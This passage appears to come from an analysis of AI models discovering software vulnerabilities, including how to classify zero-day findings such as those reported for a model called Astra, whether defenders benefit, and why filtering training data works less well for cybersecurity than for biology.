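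Like the prime factors of an RSA number, even a zero-day flaw may be new only in the sense that nobody had found it before. Many flaws are new examples of familiar errors, such as a program using memory after releasing it. A model can find one by applying a known method to code that nobody had checked carefully enough. Researchers could use public catalogues of security errors to sort discoveries into known flaws, new flaws of known types and new types of flaw. The published results for Astra give counts for the first two categories, either combined or separate, but do not show how many discoveries, if any, belong to the third.

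If models mostly find new examples of known types of flaw, software makers can run the same models on their own code and repair the flaws before attackers find them, as long as they can release fixes and users install them. A new type of flaw could affect many programs before defenders knew what to look for.

Filtering would be harder to use in cybersecurity than in biology. Knowledge of how programs fail helps people both attack and repair software, and much of it appears in ordinary programming manuals and error reports. A model can also test an attack on a copy of the software within seconds, so it could recover some missing knowledge by trial and error.
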